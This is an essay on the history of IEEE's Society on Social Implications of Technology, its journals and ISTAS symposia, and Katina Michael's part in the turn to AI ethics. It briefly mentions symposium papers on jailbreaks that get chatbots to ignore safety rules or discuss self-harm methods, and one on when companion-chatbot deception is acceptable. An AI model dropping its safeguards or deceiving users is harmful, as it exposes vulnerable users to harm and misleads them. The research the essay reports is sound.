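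They used "governance of ethical machines" to mean the standards, checks and investigations that keep people answerable for the machines. Developers would first assess a system's ethical risks and redesign it to reduce them. They would also build in a secure log of its inputs and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could find the cause of an accident and who was accountable. For explicit ethical agents, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would examine the rules or training cases. Reviewers would then check every ethical decision the agent made during a probationary period.

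This answers part of the question Michael joked about in 2016. A log can show why a driverless car braked too late, but not whether the manufacturer, the software supplier or the operator should pay. It would also be difficult to review every decision of a system that makes millions a day. In 2019 the editors thought explicit ethical agents were "neither inevitable nor imminent", so they did not treat these extra checks as urgent. That judgement has dated quickly, as companies now train widely used chatbots to reason about written ethical principles.

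Two papers in the issue take up older concerns. Sarah Spiekermann and her co-authors surveyed 124 engineers about privacy and security. Many thought both were important but did not enjoy working on them and struggled with their employers, much as Unger had described. Michael co-wrote the other paper, which proposed a way to design ethics into a capsule that travels through the body to diagnose disease and deliver drugs. She was still working on devices inside the body, but was now asking how such a device should act.

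### How the Transactions began

SSIT had a magazine but no research journal. John Impagliazzo, a professor at Hofstra University and the society's vice president of publications, had hoped since 2014 to start one. Other board members agreed that SSIT was falling short of its mission without a journal of the standard the IEEE calls "transactions". Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023) gave this account of the origins of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (the Transactions) in *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*.

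The idea for the journal came from Impagliazzo and the board. In 2016, after two years of discussion, the vice president asked Michael to lead the writing of a full proposal to the IEEE committee that approves periodicals. The proposal had to go through five stages, and a new journal was a considerable expense for a small society. The IEEE required a market survey, which its research staff conducted among IEEE readers in 2018. The first issue appeared in March 2020, with Michael as editor-in-chief. Two much larger IEEE bodies, the Computer Society and the Robotics and Automation Society, co-sponsor the journal.

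The founders set out ten "pillars", or principles, for the papers they wanted. Three bear directly on AI. Under the principle of human responsibility, engineers should ask whether they ought to build something as well as whether they can, and people remain responsible for the products they put on the market. On this view, a company could not blame its AI system for a harmful decision. Under the principle of shared decision-making, businesses and governments should listen to the people a technology affects. A 2023 article, for example, examined employers who require workers to wear exoskeletons, powered or mechanical frames that support the body. Employers may want to prevent injuries, but workers may worry about privacy, poor fit or extra tasks, and may have little power to refuse.

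The third principle is evidence. Authors should use primary sources, obtain informed consent for the data they collect, and anonymise it before sharing it. The editors do not condone web scraping (automatically copying material from websites) or unauthorised surveillance of private communities. The rule is stricter than much of the AI industry's practice. It may make some research harder, since outsiders who want to check how a platform treats its users often have no other way to get the data.

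Michael did not devise all of this alone. Pitt, a professor at Imperial College London who succeeded her at the Magazine, asked almost the same two questions, "can we do this?" and "should we do this?", in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). He also listed interdisciplinary work and a combination of advocacy and scholarship, both of which became pillars. He thanked Michael for influential discussions, so it is unclear who had these ideas first. Unlike the Magazine, the Transactions requires every article to use, extend or test a theory.

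### What the Transactions published

From 2020 to 2023 the Transactions published 112 articles, including editorials, in sixteen issues. Michael, Abbas and Roussos counted the index terms that the IEEE's online library assigned to these articles. "Ethics" appeared in 37 articles and "AI" in 36, each about a third of the total. "Law" appeared in 18, "privacy" in 11, and "facial recognition" and "machine learning" in 10 each.

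The two most cited articles, according to the citation database Scopus, concerned biometrics, facial recognition and algorithmic bias. The first issue included research on how accurately facial recognition works for different groups of people. Such research matters because a system that is accurate on average can still make more mistakes with one group, either by matching two different people or by failing to match two pictures of the same person. Michael's earlier work on biometrics had mostly concerned surveillance and consent, which would remain problems even if the system never made a mistake.

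The editors compiled these figures to celebrate the journal and invite more papers, and they chose what to count. They could less easily flatter the journal with the index terms, which the library generates, but a term does not show whether AI was a paper's main subject or what its authors concluded. The counts are good evidence that AI was one of the journal's leading subjects but poor evidence that Michael brought this about, because research on AI was growing almost everywhere in those years. The contrast with her 2015 analysis of the Magazine is only suggestive, because that analysis covered a different periodical and used the words in titles.

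### New editors and recent issues

Submissions to the Transactions grew enough that in May 2023 SSIT added a second editor-in-chief, Roba Abbas of the University of Wollongong. Michael's second three-year term ended in 2025. George Roussos, a computer scientist at Birkbeck College in London, took over as editor-in-chief in January 2026, with the psychologist Jordan Richard Schoenherr as co-editor-in-chief. According to the Magazine's announcement, *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025), Roussos had reviewed papers for ISTAS for many years, and Schoenherr had contributed papers to it between 2020 and 2024. Roussos had also edited a 2010 journal issue on RFID with Michael.

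Ketra Schmitt of Concordia University in Montreal succeeded Pitt as editor of the Magazine in January 2024. She came to the role through the symposium. A colleague, Brandiff Caron, invited her to help run the technical programme of ISTAS 2021, where Herkert guided her through organising peer review for the first time. Heather Love, who co-chaired that symposium, then encouraged her to apply for the editorship. In *A Social Technical Journey to SSIT* (2024), Schmitt thanked Michael for her mentorship, though other people had recruited her. Schmitt took a more openly political position, arguing that no technology or policy is neutral and that SSIT has a duty to defend democracy and free expression.

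Schmitt's first issue was about how AI could help meet the United Nations' sustainable development goals. When she introduced her associate editors in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, she wrote that much of that issue and other recent ones was about AI, but that the Magazine had published the same discussions about earlier technologies.

Responsibility has remained a central subject. An August 2026 article, listed in IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026), argues that AI systems cannot be held accountable because they are not moral agents, so the engineers involved must share the responsibility. In September the Magazine published a case for "war juries" after a strike on a school in Minab. Its author warned that outdated information and people's tendency to trust automated systems can spread errors quickly through military decisions. An October letter defended discussing superintelligence,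 on the grounds that society would otherwise be unprepared if it arrived. *Designing for Children's Autonomy and Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists both the September and October pieces. The older subjects still appear. An article on cyborgs came out in January 2026, according to Researcher.Life, a site that indexes journals.

The Transactions had an impact factor of 5.9 in July 2026, according to IEEE SSIT. That is more than ten times the Magazine's figure in 2015, but citation rates differ between research journals and magazines, and papers on AI now attract many citations. Researcher.Life gives the Magazine a CiteScore of 2.9, but CiteScore counts citations over four years, so it cannot be compared directly with the Transactions' impact factor.

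## The 2020 symposium and the turn to AI

Michael was general chair of ISTAS for the first time in 2020, with Roba Abbas as programme chair. Her university, Arizona State, had planned to host the meeting on its Tempe campus, but the organisers moved it online during the pandemic. It ran on 12–15 November for about sixteen hours a day, across four time zones. AI was one of the subjects that authors wrote about most, though it was not the theme.

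### Public interest technology

The theme of the 2020 symposium was public interest technology, which means designing and governing technology to serve public needs, with the people affected taking part. The name follows "public interest law", in which lawyers take up causes that paying clients would not fund. The organisers wrote in their call for papers, IEEE SSIT's *Starts Thursday November 12* (2020), that engineers should ask communities what they need before designing anything. In ASU News' *Developing public interest technology for the future*, Michael contrasted this with the attitude that if engineers build something, people will come.

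*Co-Designing the Future With Public Interest Technology* (Abbas, Hamdoun and colleagues, 2021), written by a group of the organisers that included Michael, describes the method. Under this method, engineers should design "with" people rather than "for" them, and stay involved until the community can manage the technology alone. This suits projects like SolarSPELL, a solar-powered digital library for places without internet access. Participants could learn to build one at one of the workshops. The method is harder to apply to an AI system with users in a hundred countries, because no single community can speak for all of them.

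It is also unclear who decides what the public interest is. The organisers listed that question among their topics and invited criticism of the whole idea. Abbas and colleagues noted the irony that Jigsaw, a Google company, also presents its work as serving the public.

The theme probably owed much to Michael's job at Arizona State. She chaired the university's master's programme in public interest technology, and the university was due to host the annual meeting of the Public Interest Technology University Network at the same time. The network, which the Washington think tank New America runs, had 21 member universities when the call for papers went out and 36 by September 2021, so the idea was spreading through American universities independently of SSIT.

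The two meetings shared the second day, 13 November, which Michael and Abbas organised with the network's director, Andreen Soley. Panels discussed data governance and social and environmental justice, and poets and teachers read from their work.

### How large the meeting was

The organisers reported 27 countries, more than 400 authors and about 200 papers. Abbas and colleagues called the symposium the largest ISTAS ever, with the most registrations. The number of papers needs qualifying, because the final programme (IEEE SSIT, 2020) lists papers together with one-page abstracts, panels, a discussion of a documentary film, the closing celebration and an entry titled "LED-Related Paper TBD". The organisers reminded participants that not every presentation was a paper. They had received just over 100 papers for peer review, and some of those did not pass.

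The IEEE (2020) proceedings have 77 entries but only 76 titles, because a paper on Taiwan's response to COVID-19 appears twice. A few are only a page or two long. Abbas and colleagues gave a figure of 210 accepted contributions, but they were citing a separate Arizona State volume and counted abstracts. Measured by the IEEE proceedings, the meeting was still a third larger than the 2010 meeting in Wollongong.

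The call for papers mentioned AI only in a list of emerging technologies, next to drones and facial recognition. Authors still submitted papers on AI judges in Chinese courts, bias in software that reads emotions, and whether the law can rely on AI that nobody can inspect. Eleven titles mention COVID-19 or pandemics, a subject the organisers could not have planned for when they chose the theme.

Michael co-wrote four of the published papers. Two were about brain-computer interfaces, one about body modification and one about data breaches in cloud computing. Her work at the meeting stayed close to implants and security, while many other authors were turning to AI.

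### Training AI researchers

McKane Andrus, Sarah Dean, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick compared three branches of AI research in "AI Development for the Public Interest". AI safety researchers try to keep capable systems from causing unintended harm. Fair machine learning deals with programs that treat some groups worse than others, for example in lending. Human-in-the-loop autonomy deals with machines that share control with a person, such as partly automated cars.

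They argued that the dangers each branch had faced shaped how it thinks about society, leaving it alert to some mistakes and prone to others. They took their list of mistakes from science and technology studies, where scholars use the term "abstraction traps" for the errors engineers make when they leave the social setting out of a technical problem. One trap is to assume that a program that works well in one place will work as well in another. For instance, a program that predicts which defendants will miss a court date may fail in a city where people miss court because the buses are poor.

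Andrus and his co-authors wanted graduate courses to teach the three branches together. Their diagnosis has held up well, since a company that runs a chatbot now has to worry about unintended harm, unfair treatment and human oversight in the same product. Their proposal is less convincing, because better courses help only if employers let graduates act on what they learned. It assumes that researchers make these mistakes because they weren't taught better, but the BART engineers whom SSIT's founders defended fully understood the danger and lost their jobs for raising it.

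### Shneiderman's two goals for AI

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland known for his work on how people use computers, had a 45-minute slot on the opening day. His talk is not in the proceedings, but he had already published its argument that year in the Transactions, which Michael edited.

Shneiderman divided AI research by its goals. Some researchers want to emulate human abilities, and others want to build useful applications. Both goals are legitimate, he argued, but designers get into trouble when they carry assumptions from emulation into products. He described four choices in which this happens:

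- an intelligent agent or a powerful tool
- a simulated teammate or a device that a person operates remotely
- an autonomous system or one that a person supervises
- a humanlike robot or an appliance

In each case he thought the second option usually made the better product, though he also looked for designs that combined the two. A surgical robot, for example, can steady a surgeon's hand without deciding where to cut. People can also see who is responsible for such a device more easily than for an autonomous system.

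He supported this partly by pointing to the market, where developers had tried humanlike robots many times but customers had mostly bought tools and appliances. Chatbots have since weakened that evidence, because they emulate human conversation and are among the most widely used AI products. The market may therefore not favour human control, and Shneiderman's case has to rest on safety and responsibility. It remains fairly strong on those grounds, provided the supervisor has enough time and information to disagree with the machine, but a person who approves hundreds of automated decisions an hour has only nominal control.

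### The exchange on human control

Shneiderman made the case to a wider readership in early 2021 with an essay, "Human-Centered AI", in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that a machine can be highly automated and still leave people in control. A modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, for example, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. He also wanted organisations to support this control with sound engineering, a culture of safety and independent oversight.

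Michael, Abbas and Jeremy Pitt replied in the magazine's spring issue. Their central sentence, which Abbas and colleagues later quoted, sets the aim of design as "human-centered value-sensitive socio-technical systems" that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. Michael and her co-authors therefore agreed with Shneiderman that AI should be centred on people, and they adopted the three qualities he had been using to define good AI.

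Shneiderman thought design should start with the user and the device, and asked what the user needs to see and be able to change. Michael, Abbas and Pitt wanted to start with a local community's problem and have its members take part in the design. In their "socio-technical" approach, the people, rules and working habits around a machine are part of the system.

If a hospital were considering software to rank emergency patients, Shneiderman's approach would give nurses a clear display and the power to overrule the ranking. The reply's approach would also involve nurses and patients earlier, when they could still decide that the hospital needs more staff instead. The two differ in emphasis, since Shneiderman had long favoured testing designs with users. The reply deals better with people who never operate the software, such as the patients. But it does not settle what happens when nurses,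 patients and managers want different things, while Shneiderman's approach at least makes it clear who can overrule the software.

### Licences against autonomous weapons

Cheng Lin and AJung Moon asked whether open-source licences could help regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Such weapons can use ordinary software for recognising objects or steering a drone, and developers give much of this software away. It still comes with a licence, and anyone who breaks the terms infringes the developer's copyright, so a developer could use the licence to forbid its use in weapons.

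The idea was attractive partly because diplomacy was slow. By 2020, governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations for six years without agreeing on a ban, whereas a developer can change a licence without anyone else's consent.

Lin and Moon called their analysis preliminary. The main difficulty is enforcing the restriction. A copyright owner has to find out about a breach and then sue, but armies keep their software secret and an armed group will not appear in court. Anyone can also keep using an earlier version that the developer released without the restriction. The restriction also conflicts with the most widely accepted definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude a field of use.

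Later events support this. Anyone can download Meta's Llama language models, but their licence prohibited military use. Researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted one of the models anyway, and in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Licences may still deter companies that have a reputation and assets to lose. They could also give engineers a formal reason to object when an employer wants to put their code in a weapon.

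### A standard for machines that imitate empathy

One paper at the meeting contributed directly to the writing of an ethics standard on empathic technology, meaning systems that detect people's emotions or respond as if they shared them. In it, Randy Soper, Karen Bennet, Pablo Rivas and a co-author who publishes as Mathana worked on use cases for the standard, which are detailed examples of how people might use a product. A standards committee can use them to check that its rules cover real situations, such as a car that judges whether its driver is angry.

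The IEEE published the finished standard, IEEE 7014, in 2024. By then people were talking to chatbots about their private lives, and a second project had begun on IEEE P7014.1, a recommended practice for general-purpose AI that acts as a user's partner. A recommended practice advises developers on good methods and is less strict than a standard. dblp's *ISTAS 2024* lists a paper by Bennet and five others on P7014.1, which was still a draft, as the "P" shows.

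The paper's title begins "When is Deception OK?" A companion chatbot that tells a grieving user it is sorry may give comfort, but the user may also come to believe that it cares. Telling users that they are talking to a machine solves only part of this problem, since people can know that and still become attached.

The standard is good evidence that work discussed at ISTAS reached AI governance, but weaker evidence of Michael's influence, because the project existed before its members came to her symposium and she is not an author of either paper.

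### AI becomes the theme

People other than Michael chaired every symposium from 2021 to 2025, according to IEEE SSIT. The themes were technology stewardship and responsible innovation in 2021, digital and societal transformations in 2022, and technology and analytics for global development in 2023, so the turn to AI was not immediate.

The 2021 theme has a link to Michael's meeting. Jason Lajoie and two colleagues had presented a paper there on "technological stewardship", the idea that engineers should take responsibility for how society uses what they build. Lajoie and Heather Love, one of the 2021 chairs, had written another paper for the meeting. Michael's symposium may have helped by bringing these people together, but the idea of stewardship came from them.

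AI became the official theme of the symposium in Puebla, Mexico, in September 2024. The call for papers, IEEE SSIT's *ISTAS 2024*, added "& Traditional Topics", and some papers covered Brazilian electricity grids, rural women's groups in India and parents' worries about the game platform Roblox. The AI papers included one on jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) and one on computer science students' attitudes to AI ethics. The second day included a panel on the risks of generative AI, according to IEEE SSIT's *IEEE ISTAS 2024*. Michael had no paper in the proceedings.

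The 2025 meeting, at Santa Clara University in California, had the theme "AI Evolution and Revolution". The organisers asked how society should guide AI to gain its benefits and limit its risks, according to IEEE Region 6's *ISTAS 2025*. The IEEE proceedings (2025) include papers on legal personhood for AI, security flaws in code that AI writes and revises, the climate effects of data centres, and jailbreaks that get chatbots to discuss methods of self-harm. The closing panel discussed AI tools for American animal shelters, according to IEEE SSIT's *ISTAS 2025 in Santa Clara, CA, “AI Evolution and Revolution” Wraps Up* (2025).

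In 2025, Michael and seven co-authors contributed a paper on technology impact assessment for peace and stability in Australia and India. Its title does not mention AI.

SSIT scheduled the 2026 symposium for 14–16 October in Thiruvananthapuram, in the Indian state of Kerala, which also hosted the 2016 meeting. Its list of symposia gives no theme or chairs for it. SSIT also announced its first Ethics Week that year, and its page for the week lists the August article on responsibility for AI.

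### Counting the AI titles

Titles give a rough measure of how far the symposium turned to AI. The count below includes titles that name AI, machine or deep learning, neural networks, language models, robots, or autonomous vehicles, weapons or drones, including by common abbreviations. The 2010 titles come from the contents list of the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology meeting at Wollongong, and the titles for the other years come from the lists already described.

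| Year | Titles | AI titles | Share | Michael's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57 | 0 | 0% | Programme chair, four papers |
| 2020 | 76 | 17 | 22% | General chair, four papers |
| 2024 | 42 | 16 | 38% | No paper |
| 2025 | 53 | 32 | 60% | One paper |

The 2013 Toronto symposium fits the trend, with one of 36 titles counted under a looser test. Two more titles from 2020 are about drones but don't mention autonomy, and two from 2025 mention "artificial agents" or "artificial moral agents". Including these borderline cases would raise the shares only slightly, to 25% for 2020 and 64% for 2025.

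The count overstates the growth of AI ethics. Some of the 2025 papers use machine learning to design materials or classify Alzheimer's disease and are not mainly about the effects of AI on society. Authors may also now write "AI" where they would once have written "algorithm" or "data mining".

The steepest rise came after 2020, when Michael was no longer choosing programmes or chairing the meeting. It also followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI a subject for nearly every conference on technology. Even in 2020, SSIT was not early to the subject. The IEEE had been running an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems since 2016, and computer scientists had started two large annual conferences in 2018, one on fairness and accountability and the other on AI, ethics and society. The symposium would very probably have turned to AI under any chair.

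Individual papers give somewhat better evidence of influence. In 2022, Gilbert, Dean, Lambert and Zick, four of the five researchers who had compared the branches of AI research, proposed "reward reports" with two others. These are public documents in which developers record what a learning system is built to maximise, and which they update as the system changes, so that outsiders can check it. The proposal continues the 2020 paper's focus on the social setting of a technical system. Shneiderman developed his four design choices in a 2022 book, also called *Human-Centered AI*.

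Michael gave both arguments a platform, and Shneiderman's a place in a journal as well. She also helped to continue the discussions from the 2020 meeting through three special issues in 2021, two of them in the Transactions. But Shneiderman was already famous in his field, and Gilbert and his colleagues were working with AI researchers who had no connection to SSIT, so both lines of work would probably have continued without her.
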